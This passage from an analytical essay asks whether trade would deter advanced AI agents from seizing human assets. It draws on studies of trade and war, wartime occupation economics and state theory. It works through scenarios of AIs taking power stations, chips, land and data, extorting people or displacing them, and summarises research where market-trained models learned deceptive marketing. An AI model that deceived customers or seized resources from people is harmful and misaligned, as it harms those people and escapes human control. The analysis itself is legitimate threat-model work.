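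A more direct test comes from Batu El and James Zou of Stanford, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They further trained small language models on whatever won over simulated customers. In one comparison, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, even though the models were told to stick to the facts. Similar training to win votes produced more disinformation. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes, believed that competition for a customer's favour would make sellers sensitive to the customer's wishes. These models did become better at pleasing customers, but they also learned to mislead them.

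So when researchers changed the market pressure itself, the models behaved worse, and no test so far has shown commerce making a model more honest. The experiment was small and its customers were simulated, but the mechanism is ordinary. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, and a customer who doesn't notice a lie rewards it. This is probably manageable for AIs of roughly human ability, because developers can train for honesty directly and buyers who catch an agent lying can choose another one.

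Gentle dispositions would matter more in later AIs, because people would have little left to offer them in trade. The Indian ports give some reason for hope, because peace there lasted after the trading arrangement that produced it had ended. But a developer, or an AI that controls its own training, can change a model's dispositions whenever they become a disadvantage, whereas no one could rewrite the customs and institutions that people in those towns passed from one generation to the next.

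## How trade raises the cost of fighting

A shopkeeper with no sympathy for his customers still has a reason not to rob them, because they would stop coming. The opportunity cost of war is everything a side gives up by fighting, and for trading partners much of that is the trade itself. This incentive works on selfish parties as well as gentle ones, so it could restrain an AI agent whose training gave it no scruples.

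Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 40 to each country, so each will accept a share of at least 40, and they can settle on any share between 40 and 60. Now suppose they also have trade worth 15 to each, which war would end. Each will now accept a share as low as 25, because it keeps the trade as well. They can settle on any share between 25 and 75, a range of 50 instead of 20.

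The wider range matters because governments misjudge their chances. If both countries think they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects a war to be worth 55. Without trade, no division of 100 can satisfy both. With trade, each will settle for 40, so they can still reach a deal. But the wider range also includes deals that are worse for one side. A country that would have fought rather than accept less than 40 may now accept 25, so trade can make peace more likely without making it fairer.

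### Norman Angell and 1914

The First World War broke out between countries that had traded heavily with each other for decades, and many people think it disproved the theory. It certainly damaged the reputation of the journalist Norman Angell. Angell (1910), in *The Great Illusion*, argued that a modern nation could no longer enrich itself by conquest, because wealth had come to depend on credit and on contracts that crossed borders. A conqueror who confiscated property would destroy that credit and much of his own country's wealth with it, while a conqueror who left property alone would gain nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell wrote, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. He also pointed out that Belgian bonds paying 3 per cent sold for 96 and German ones for 82, so investors evidently did not think a large army made a country a safer borrower. (In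 1914 the German army marched into Belgium.)

Angell thought that war between modern states was irrational, but that governments might still start one because they wrongly believed it would pay. His critics often say he thought war had become impossible, which is a misreading, as the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out. As early as 1912, when war broke out in the Balkans, one magazine announced his "débâcle", and Winston Churchill made a speech against people who called the danger of war an illusion. Angell (1912) replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* that it was "not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits".

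Other critics attacked Angell's actual argument. *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'* (Barrow, 1914), dated three days after the assassination at Sarajevo, questioned whether military power had become futile. Angell also weakened his own case, according to the historian Martin Ceadel in 1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015). His main argument was that a German army that emptied the Bank of England would lose a thousand times what it took, because the financial system would collapse. He also claimed that new territory never benefits a country, because wealth belongs to individuals. If so, a country would lose nothing by surrendering territory, and it would be hard to see why Britain needed the defence budget that Angell promised not to cut.

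The war of 1914 therefore shows that trade does not make war impossible, but Angell did not claim that it did. He claimed that conquest was no longer profitable, and the war does not refute that, since a country can start a war and end up poorer. The war also shows that trade deters leaders only if they know roughly what they would lose and care about that loss more than about whatever they hope to win or are afraid of. Leaders misjudge the losses from war partly because of human limits. An AI agent that calculated better might avoid the wars that people start by mistake, but it would also be better at identifying profitable wars.

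### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Judging how much trade usually matters requires evidence from more than one war. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and counted every year in which one country displayed or used force against the other. They found 2,390 such cases among about 536,000 observations, each covering one pair in one year. Only 453 of these cases involved wars with at least 1,000 military deaths.

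In the model, two governments are in a dispute, and each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. The probability that they settle is proportional to (L/V)², where L is their combined loss from fighting and V measures how uncertain they are about each other. Doubling L makes a settlement four times as likely, up to the point where settlement is certain.

Trade with the rival raises L, but trade with other countries lowers it. A country that buys all its grain from its neighbour would go hungry in a war with that neighbour, whereas a country that also buys from ten others would lose little of its supply. This assumes that a war cuts trade between the enemies but not their trade with other countries, which is roughly what the data show. A conflict reduced trade between the two sides by more than 35 per cent, and that trade took about 17 years to recover. Their imports from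 other countries fell by at most about 5 per cent.

The results fitted the model. Martin and colleagues calculated that in 2000 two countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had a 4.46 per cent chance of a military conflict in a year. The figure would have been 4.81 per cent if they had traded with each other as little as in 1970, and 3.41 per cent if they had traded that little with the rest of the world. With both kinds of trade at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 per cent, so thirty years of globalisation had raised the risk between near neighbours by about a fifth. The effect was tiny for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

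The evidence that trade with other countries makes war between two rivals more likely is stronger than the evidence that trade between the rivals makes it less likely. The link between trade with a rival and peace was only weakly significant in their preferred estimate, and it disappeared when they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict. The model also implies that globalisation makes a world war less likely, because when every country belongs to one of two opposing coalitions, neither side has anyone else to trade with. The outbreak of the First World War in 1914, when trade was already highly globalised, fits badly with that, although a less likely war can still happen.

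In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) had trouble reproducing Martin and colleagues' results with data from 1976 to 2014. Both effects appeared when he used trade in the same year as the conflict, but neither was significant when he used trade from four years earlier, as they had done. Earlier trade is the better test because a conflict can reduce trade in the year it happens. He also reports impossible values in a variable the original study used to separate cause from effect, and the method stopped working once he corrected them.

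Ito's estimates link trade with peace, mainly between democracies. For them, doubling trade went with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the yearly chance of a dispute. He considers this small, but disputes occurred in only 0.44 per cent of his observations, so the fall is roughly a tenth of the average risk. The link was weak or absent if either country was authoritarian, and not significant if both were. His explanation is that exporters and consumers who stand to lose from a war can vote a government out. A dictator can ignore them, much as investors in the British Empire could ignore the taxpayers who paid for its defence.

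### A natural experiment with air freight

Friendly countries trade more, so in all such studies trade might be a sign of peace rather than a cause of it. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem using data from 1962 to 2014. Air freight became much cheaper over that period, which helped trade most between countries whose sea route is much longer than the flight. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article for the Washington think tank CSIS co-written by one of the researchers, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq. A ship between them travels 14,000 kilometres, and a plane less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheap air freight changed little for them.

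Diplomacy cannot change the shape of a coastline, so if conflict fell more between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq than between pairs like Germany and Norway as air freight improved, the extra trade is a likely cause. The researchers found this pattern, and estimate that doubling the trade between two countries cuts the probability of a militarised conflict by about 30 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent would fall to 0.7 per cent. They found the same result in a second test, which used the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985. The opening suddenly shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia and increased trade between them.

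This is the best evidence so far that trade causes peace, though it is less clear that the fear of losing trade is the reason. Planes carry travellers as well as goods, and Feng and colleagues also found that governments whose countries traded more were less likely to see each other as enemies. Some of the peace may therefore come from contact and changed attitudes. The result doesn't contradict the finding that trade with third countries makes fighting cheaper, because it concerns the trade between two countries. General growth in world trade changes both kinds of trade.

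### Who pays for the peace

Albert Hirschman, who later traced the history of *doux commerce*, argued in 1945 that a country can coerce others that depend on trade with it. The CSIS article gives Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 as one example.

In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) calculate how trade might affect the risk of war between the United States and China. They define a country's opportunity cost of war as the logarithm of its consumption in peace minus the logarithm of its consumption in war. A country whose consumption would fall from 100 to 90 has a cost of about 0.105. In their model, the side with the higher cost makes a concession to keep the peace. China's concession in the mid-1990s was equivalent to 0.2 per cent of American consumption. It had vanished by 2015 because Americans had come to depend much more on Chinese goods. The same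 growth in trade had raised the two countries' joint cost of war, which made war less likely. High American tariffs would reverse both changes, so the United States would have to concede less but run a greater risk of war.

These figures come from a simulated war, and nobody has observed the payments. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it applies whenever one party needs the other more. If people relied on AIs for food and medicine, while AIs needed little from people, trade might still keep the peace, but largely on the AIs' terms.

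### When trade leads to more arms

*Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) describes several cases in which trade makes rivals arm more heavily. Suppose two countries dispute some land and start exporting what it produces. The land becomes more valuable, so both spend more on arms to get it, and the extra arms can cost them more than the trade brings in. Colombian paramilitaries responded similarly when the price of oil rose. If the two countries instead import what the land produces, the land becomes less valuable and they arm less.

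Rivals that sell the same product to other countries also have a reason to arm. A country that takes its rival's resources gains both the resources and a higher price for its exports, because the rival then produces less. Rivals that sell different products to each other have less reason to arm, because a country that weakens its supplier has to pay more for its imports.

Trade can also shift the balance of power. A small country usually gains proportionally more from trade than a large one, and in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model it spends a larger share of the gain on arms. The large country stays ahead, but by less, and it may end up worse off than if it had never traded. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also report some evidence that countries spend more on their armed forces when trade with rivals is expensive, and less when trade with friends is expensive.

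The shift in power resembles Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs start with almost nothing and grow strong by earning money. The disputed land is like electricity and sites for data centres, which become more valuable, and more rewarding to seize, if the work of AI agents sells well.

### What human-level AIs would lose

AIs of roughly human ability would lose a great deal by fighting people. They would depend on people to run power stations, make chips, repair machines and buy their services, and they could not quickly find substitutes. For trade to deter these AIs from fighting, they must want what it gives them and bear the loss themselves when it stops, but they need not have a body or a conscience.

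The second condition may not hold for an AI agent that trades for its owner and keeps none of the profit. Such an agent loses little if the customers leave, which puts it in much the same position as Ito's dictator. Letting AIs own what they earn would give them more to lose, which is part of the argument for granting them legal rights.

Martin and colleagues found that a country with many trading partners has less reason to avoid a war with any one of them. Similarly, as AIs became more numerous and varied, each could buy more of what it needed from other AIs and would lose less from a break with people.

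### How a much less able person can still gain from trade

Even if later AIs do every job better than any person, people could still have something worth buying, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making something when it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does.

| | Reports in a day | Or inspections in a day | Reports given up for each inspection |
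| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

*Invented figures for an AI agent that writes reports and can also inspect machinery through a robot.*

The AI is a hundred times better than the person at writing reports and ten times better at inspections. In the time each takes to do one inspection, the AI could write two reports and the person only a fifth of one. Suppose they trade one report for each inspection. The person does five inspections and gets five reports, instead of the one they could have written in that time. The AI writes five reports and gets five inspections, which would have taken it as long as writing ten reports. Both gain, even though the person is worse at both tasks.

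### When the land is worth more than the worker

The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. It does not cover a third possibility, taking the other party's resources.

A person needs food, space and energy to keep working. Suppose a person's whole output is worth 1 unit a day to an AI, but the land and energy that sustain the person would yield 5 units a day if the AI used them for solar panels and computers. Trade could bring the AI at most 1 unit a day, even if it paid the person nothing. If the AI removed the person, it would lose that 1 unit and gain 5, a net gain of 4 units a day. If the removal cost 1,000 units, the AI would recover that cost in 250 days. Trade still raises the cost of predation here, but not enough to prevent it.

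The AI might not need to use force, because it could displace people by outbidding them for land, which is commerce rather than predation. A tenant whose work is worth at most 1 cannot pay the rent on land that an AI would rent for 5. Scottish landlords evicted many thousands of Highland tenants in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, often because sheep brought in more than the tenants' rents did.

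The land and energy needed to support people matter little while AIs need their work, because a person who keeps a power station running is worth far more to an AI than the land under his house. They become decisive once machines can do the same work with less of both.

### Ants and mosquitoes

People who expect powerful AIs to ignore or destroy humanity often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks the obstacle is that people can't explain the job or the pay to ants. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or the floor of a café. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, about $3 worth of sugar, so a colony might work for $5. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Grace concludes that the comparison fails because AIs will be able to talk to people.

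Barnett has made a similar point about mosquitoes. People would supply them with stored blood if they agreed to stop biting, and both sides would gain. No such deal exists because people can't negotiate with mosquitoes, not because mosquitoes are weak. A critic replied that people may soon be able to exterminate them. Barnett answered that technology would probably also make stored blood cheaper, and that a rational agent chooses the cheapest way to get what it wants.

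Both are right that a difference in power does not by itself rule out trade, but being able to talk is not enough to produce it. Jamaican planters could talk to the people they enslaved and could have offered them wages. People can also communicate fairly well with dogs and horses, but mostly own these animals rather than trade with them.

The comparisons also leave out the upkeep of a trading partner. One critic of Grace's essay argued that people would stop hiring ants as soon as they could build something that did the same work with fewer resources. Grace accepts that ants can do many things people cannot, and that people may one day lack such an advantage over AIs. People would have to exterminate the mosquitoes only once, but trading with them would require blood every year. In return, the mosquitoes would stop biting, so their bargaining power comes from the harm they do. The example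 therefore offers little comfort to people who could no longer harm an AI.

### Skills that can be copied

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another AI researcher, doubts that advanced AIs would need to trade much. He argues that people specialise and trade because they have different skills and cannot easily pass them on. An electrician with toothache goes to a dentist because learning dentistry would take her years, but an AI that needs a new skill could copy the weights of a model that already has it. He thinks AIs that copy, share and merge their weights might specialise little, and might even combine into a single agent. If he is right, much of the peaceful exchange among people happens because they learn slowly.

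Copying would not remove every reason to trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos list sources of gain other than differences in technique, including differences in resources and the savings from large-scale production. Two copies of one model with separate owners or aims could still gain by trading if one had cheap electricity and the other had spare chips. AIs may also specialise because a small model trained for one task is cheaper to run than a large one that can do everything. But these are reasons for AIs to trade with one another, and people would have a part in that trade only if they owned the electricity or the chips.

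The AI agent's ability to copy itself also weakens the human inspector's position. The agent was willing to give one report for an inspection because its own time was scarce, and in the time each inspection took, it could have written two reports. If it can start another copy that does inspections using resources worth a tenth of a report each, it will give nobody more than that for an inspection. Five inspections would then earn the person at most half a report, which is less than the one report the person could write alone in the same time. The law of comparative advantage still holds, but no rate of exchange would now benefit both. Finnveden's worry about AI wages has the same basis.

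### What people might still sell

This outcome is not certain, because running more copies requires more chips. Peter Salib, who wrote the case for AI property rights with Simon Goldstein, imagines an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may prefer to use them all for its search and pay people to look after the servers. It could pay them with something they value highly and it can make cheaply, such as a vaccine. The economist Noah Smith has similarly argued that people could keep well-paid jobs if AI labour stays scarce. Both accept that this depends on what is scarce. A shortage of chips would help human workers because they don't use them up, but people need land and energy, and AIs might outbid them if those ran short.

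People may also keep paying for things because a person made them, such as handmade furniture or live music. That could support a large economy among people. But it would restrain AIs from fighting only if they wanted these things too, because otherwise they would lose nothing if people stopped making them.

Barnett expects people to retire and live partly on income from property. In the example, a person who owned the land could rent it to the AI for 4 units a day and live far better than by working for at most 1. The AI would also gain from the lease, because it would keep the remaining 1 unit. But it would keep all 5 if it seized the land, so owning property would make the person a more tempting target, as in the contest model.

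## Which kinds of wealth can be seized

Land is worth about as much to a thief as to its owner, and it cannot run away. Much of the wealth in rich countries is different. A software firm consists mainly of what its staff know, and its staff can leave. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance (1996), in *The Rise of the Virtual State*, argued that developed countries were setting aside territorial ambitions and competing for a larger share of world output instead. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, he wrote, its forces ransacked the computers in Kuwait City and found that the money in the bank accounts had already left electronically. (The oilfields were still there.)

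Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argued that conquering an advanced economy would bring poor returns even if everyone obeyed. Earlier writers had mostly based their case on resistance, expecting a conquered people to strike or work slowly.

Several of his reasons concern skilled work. A conqueror could once ship captured machinery home, but many modern machines are of little use without people trained to run and service them. Skilled work is also hard to supervise. A guard can see whether a labourer is digging, but not whether an engineer gazing out of the window is solving a problem or wasting time. Close supervision also tends to discourage new ideas. Investors, too, would hesitate to fund risky ventures if no voters or courts could stop the ruler from confiscating the proceeds.

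Other reasons concern supply networks. An invader who captured a car industry used to get nearly everything needed to make a car. By the 1990s the engine might come from one country, the body panels from a second and the transmission from a third. An invader who captured the transmission factory could still sell to the foreign car maker, but Brooks expected the car maker to look for another supplier for fear of sanctions, bombing and confiscation. Without new investment, the captured factory would soon be out of date.

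Brooks added that companies can often buy what their governments might once have conquered. In 1989, American parent companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. He thought this helped explain why the United States did not want to invade Canada.

He did not consider any one of these arguments decisive, and he had almost no cases to test them on, because nobody had conquered a highly advanced economy since the Second World War.

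### What ruthless occupiers got

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found, however, that occupiers in older conquests extracted a great deal from industrial societies if they were ruthless enough to suppress resistance and compel people to collaborate. The book examines the German occupations of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of western Europe in the Second, the occupation of Germany's Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe.

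Liberman thought modern economies might even be easier to exploit, because people who grow no food of their own can be starved into working. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued that a conqueror would have to ban the computers and photocopiers a modern economy depends on, because dissidents would use them too. Liberman replied that cameras, hidden microphones and computer databases also help the police.

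He concluded that a conqueror could count a vassal as worth about half as much as a committed ally, and he thought this estimate conservative. If a government can put 40 per cent of its own country's output into a war, for example, and can extract 20 per cent of a conquered country's, then the conquered country's output is worth half as much to the war effort as the same amount produced at home.

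Conquest failed to pay in some of his cases. The Germans in Belgium during the First World War, and at first the occupiers of the Ruhr, gained little because, in his view, they were not ruthless enough. Elsewhere the occupier cared more about strategy than profit, the territory was too poor, or the occupation ended before investments there could pay off.

Liberman deliberately left out the costs of winning the war and of retaliation by other countries, and he accepted that conquest usually loses money once these are included. Japan's expansion into South-East Asia led to war with the far stronger United States, as Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* recounts, and Soviet domination of eastern Europe provoked the creation of NATO and an expensive arms race. Liberman shows that industrial wealth can survive seizure, so an attacker who expects the costs of war and retaliation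 to be low has little reason to hold back.

Brooks objected that Liberman studied only countries that an invader had managed to subdue. This leaves out Britain in 1940, where the determination that helped keep the Germans out might also have made the British hard to exploit. Brooks also thought the Soviet case counted against Liberman's view. One estimate put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with almost two-thirds of it spent in eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the subsidy to his eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman answered that those allies spent even more on their own armies, which served Soviet defence, but it is doubtful that Czech or Polish soldiers would have fought hard for Moscow.

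These are good reasons to discount the Soviet case and to doubt that every country would be as easy to exploit as those in the sample, but they do much less to weaken his best case, occupied France.

### How Germany made France pay

After defeating France in 1940, Germany left a French government at Vichy. That government ran economic policy and mostly cooperated. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Germany needed fewer than 40,000 troops to hold the country, many of them unfit or too old for the front.

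Germany charged France far more for the occupation than it actually cost. The French central bank opened an account for the German authorities and credited it with 400 million francs a day. German buyers used this money to pay French firms for trucks, aircraft and food. A French treasury official, Pierre Arnoult, later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Germany also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by at least half, which made French goods even cheaper.

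So much new money would normally have pushed up prices quickly. The Vichy government tried to take it back by raising taxes and pressing banks and savers to buy government bonds, while it controlled prices and wages. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* reports that, over the whole occupation, taxes covered 30 per cent of the transfer, borrowing 36 per cent and newly created money 34 per cent. The French central bank had little room to refuse. In a statement quoted by INHA, the French institute of art history, the Germans said that if a country's central bank would not supply the money, they would found a new one.

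The daily charge fell to 300 million francs in 1941, because the Germans could not spend it all, and rose to 500 million at the end of 1942, when the war in Russia was going badly.

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

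*Figures from White. They leave out the looting that followed the invasion.*

Official output figures leave out the black market, so these shares are somewhat too high. If illegal trade added a fifth to output, the payments in 1943 were about 46 per cent of the total. Adjusted for inflation, the payments over the whole period equal 111 per cent of France's 1939 output, or 147 per cent including the loot.

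*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a model of the French economy to estimate how much the French lost through wartime government spending, of which the payments were the largest part. The estimated loss was equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in consumption every year for twenty years. Adding the labour draft, wage controls and other wartime policies raises it to about 20 per cent. Both numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and the published version of the study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), describes its estimates as a lower bound.

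Germany plainly gained a lot, though its gains were not the same as France's losses. Scherner and White report in their introduction to *Paying for Hitler's War* that foreign countries covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. All three had advanced economies, and Scherner and White attribute the difference to politics.

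The Germans still had to take account of French workers. Fritz Sauckel, who ran the labour draft, wanted to move them to Germany, and by 1943 about 1.4 million Frenchmen were working there, including prisoners of war. The draft drove many others into the resistance. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, exempted the workers in some plants from the draft because French factories could not produce more while they were losing staff. German employers in France also paid more than the law allowed French firms to pay.

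France's economy in 1940 was built on farms, mines and factories, so its experience does not refute Brooks's claims about economies built on knowledge. His strongest arguments also concern losses that build up slowly, such as inventions and investments that never get made. Those losses would matter to an occupier planning for decades, but much less to one that needed trucks within months.

### Why oil attracts war

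Oil has few of the features that are supposed to protect modern wealth. It stays in the ground if its owners flee, a small workforce can pump it, and buyers all over the world want it. If the type of wealth affects whether conquest is profitable, we would expect countries to fight over oil more often than over most other things.

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, tested this by measuring how far oilfields lie from the borders between countries. When only one of two countries had oil and it lay close to the border, conflict was about three times as likely as when neither had any. Their theory also predicts more conflict when both countries have oil but one country's fields are much nearer the border, because that country has more to lose from a small advance by its neighbour.

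The effect of distance makes the result more convincing. Countries with oil differ from others in wealth, type of government and other ways, but these differences would not by themselves explain why oil near a border is more dangerous than oil far from one. Oil near a border is easier to seize because an army has to advance only a few kilometres to reach it.

### What AI agents would want to take

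AI agents with very different goals would have uses for much the same assets.

| Asset | Use to an AI agent | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Running more copies, or faster ones | Make, install and replace them |
| Power stations | Electricity for the chips | Operate, supply and repair them |
| Factories | Chips, robots and spare parts | Run production lines and supply materials |
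| Land | Sites for data centres and solar panels | Build and maintain what stands on it |
| Data | Training, research and knowledge of markets | Produce much of the new data |

Data are the easiest kind of wealth to take. An intruder can copy a file in minutes, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. Easy copying weakens Rosecrance's argument that skills are safe from conquerors because people carry them in their heads and can flee. An AI model's skills are in its weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets skilled labor that cannot flee, though the thief still needs chips to run the model.

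The physical assets are harder to take, and at present they would soon stop working without people. A data centre needs technicians to replace failed parts, and a chip factory depends on specialised machines and materials from several countries. An AI agent might get control of either by breaking into its computers, but like the invader with the transmission factory, it would then rely on suppliers who no longer wanted to deal with it. Buying the same assets, as American firms did in Canada, would avoid this problem, but only if the law let AI agents own them or someone bought them on the agents' behalf.

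The French case suggests that a taker could instead leave people in charge and demand a share of what they produce. An extortionist doesn't need to understand how a factory works, but does need to maintain the threat for as long as the payments continue. The German army could return to any town that stopped cooperating, whereas AIs of roughly human ability would make their threats from servers that people could switch off.

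### Why an occupier has to pay the engineers

Suppose a power station produces electricity worth 100 a day to an AI, and the owners charge 80 for it. The AI gains 20 a day by buying the electricity. If it seizes the station and the engineers walk out, it gains nothing. If it forces them to stay, they may do the minimum and let the value of the output fall to 60, and guarding them may cost another 15, which leaves 45. The AI does better to pay them 30 a day for good work and keep 70. Paying them is better than forcing them as long as their wages total less than 55 a day.

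The engineers can bargain over their pay because the AI cannot easily make them work well, but the owners have still lost the station. Seizing it and paying the engineers leaves the AI 50 a day better off than buying the electricity, so the owners are safe only if a takeover would cost more than that or the engineers would refuse to work for whoever carried it out. Most French workers did not refuse. People might be less willing to work for an AI that had attacked them, but workers with families to feed have often had little choice.

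Now suppose the AI has machines that can run the station for 10 a day. It keeps 90 after a seizure, so it gains 70 a day more than by buying. No engineer can ask for more than 10, and a walkout no longer threatens it. The engineers are as skilled as before, but their pay falls because they have lost their bargaining power. (Skaperdas and Vaidya make a similar point about people, showing that where conflict is possible, pay depends on power as well as productivity.)

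Automation would weaken most of Brooks's other arguments too. An AI that does its own research does not need to worry about discouraging human inventors, nor does it need to reassure investors if it pays for its own projects. An unstaffed power station is much like an oilfield, because it stays where it is and supplies whoever controls it.

Supply networks would protect people for longer. An AI whose robots could run a captured chip factory would still need machines, chemicals and spare parts from other countries, which could stop selling them. That protection would last until the AI's own factories could make all of these supplies.

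## The state's monopoly on violence as the condition for peaceful wealth

In 1938, a German buyer who wanted French trucks had to pay with German money. By 1941, he could pay with money the occupiers had taken from the French. The factories had hardly changed, but no French army defended them any more. This suggests a simpler explanation for peaceful wealth: people trade because someone stronger would punish them for stealing. If so, whether AI agents would trade peacefully depends mostly on whether anyone could police them.

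### Hobbes, Weber and Elias

Thomas Hobbes gave this explanation its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a common power that people fear, he argued, nobody farms or builds much, because nobody can be sure of keeping the results. Even people who want only safety have a reason to strike before a neighbour does. They escape this danger by submitting to a sovereign who can punish anyone who breaks a promise.

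In a lecture in 1919 the German sociologist Max Weber made the monopoly on legitimate violence part of the definition of a state.

In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), Norbert Elias, another German sociologist, argued that manners became gentler because people learned to control themselves as the state's monopoly on violence grew and as they came to depend on one another economically. A knight in 1200 might gain a field by attacking his neighbour, but a courtier in 1700 would lose his place at court for it. Eisner reports that historians of crime found their homicide figures fitted Elias's theory surprisingly well, but he warns that people devised or adopted most such explanations after seeing the trend. Because Elias's two causes grew together, historians also cannot tell from the fit which had the greater effect.

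### Why a bandit might settle down

Hobbes imagined people agreeing to have a sovereign. The economist Mancur Olson (1993) replied in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that nobody has ever found a large society that began that way. A band of 50 or 100 people can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a country of a million, anyone who tries to establish order bears all of the risk and gets about a millionth of the gain.

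Olson found his answer while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he used his army to suppress bandits, and most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson calls a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so people in his path have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit stays to tax the same people next year, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile.

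Suppose a village would grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed it, and grows one sack less for every percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler takes | Villagers keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Invented figures that illustrate Olson's argument.*

A selfish ruler stops raising the tax at 50 per cent, because a higher rate would shrink the harvest so much that he would get less. He also receives half of any extra grain, so he will spend 5 sacks on a canal if it adds more than 10 to the harvest. He won't build one that adds only 8, although the village as a whole would gain from it.

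The restraint depends on having only one ruler. If two bandits tax the same village and each sets the rate best for himself, each will charge a third. The harvest falls to 33 sacks. Each bandit gets 11 and the villagers keep 11. With nine bandits, the combined tax rate is 90 per cent and the villagers keep a single sack.

Whether a ruler seizes property also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. An ox worth 10 sacks of grain might earn him 2 sacks a year in tax. He will leave it alone if he expects to rule for ten years and seize it if he expects to rule for three. Olson thought this explained why monarchs so often confiscated property, refused to repay loans and debased the coinage. He also thought it was one reason subjects shout "long live the king" with some sincerity. No court can hold an autocrat to a promise not to confiscate property.

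Olson expected a governing majority to tax less than an autocrat, even if it was just as selfish. Suppose the tax rate that raises the most money is one-third. The last dollar collected then reduces national income by three dollars, which costs an autocrat one dollar in lost tax, so he gains nothing. A majority that also earns a third of the country's income loses that dollar and another one from its own earnings. A ruler therefore has more reason to limit taxes if it also earns income in the economy it taxes.

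The economist Tyler Cowen never found the theory fully convincing. He pointed out that it treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, which Stalin and Mao were not (*Are stationary bandits better?*, Marginal Revolution, 2006). Olson did allow for expensive tastes, and wrote that most of the harm autocrats do comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. But a ruler who values something else above revenue may destroy the people who supply that revenue. The theory therefore shows how a selfish ruler could be better than anarchy, but not that rulers usually are.

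### The state as a protection racket

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared early European governments to gangsters. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for its reduction. He thought many governments fit this definition because they provoke or invent foreign dangers and are often themselves the largest threat to their subjects' livelihoods.

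He used the historian Frederic Lane's account of how protection can be profitable. If a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in tax, he makes a profit of 25 million. His merchants may gain too. A merchant who pays 10 pounds for protection abroad has a 5-pound advantage over foreign rivals who pay their own princes 15.

For a long time kings had no monopoly on violence. They hired bandits to raid their enemies, and demobilised soldiers and sailors often became bandits and pirates. Kings could not go to war without lords who brought their own armies, and those lords might turn against them. The Tudors broke up the great English lords' private armies and tore down their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in the 1620s, but the royal monopoly took about another half century to become effective.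 Governments used tax exemptions and honorary offices to buy off the lords they could not defeat.

Tilly also explains why some of these rackets came to serve their customers. When ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers made concessions such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. War also made rulers depend on merchants for loans. Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, at 12.5 per cent interest, to continue a war. By 1715 the royal debt had reached about 3 billion francs, or roughly eighteen years of revenue. A king who borrows this much needs rich subjects, so he has a reason to protect commerce.

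Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and it is best read as a summary of his historical work on France and its neighbours. Still, it makes predation and protection look much harder to tell apart, because on its account peaceful wealth in Europe grew under the protection of the most successful predators.

### What happens when enforcement stops

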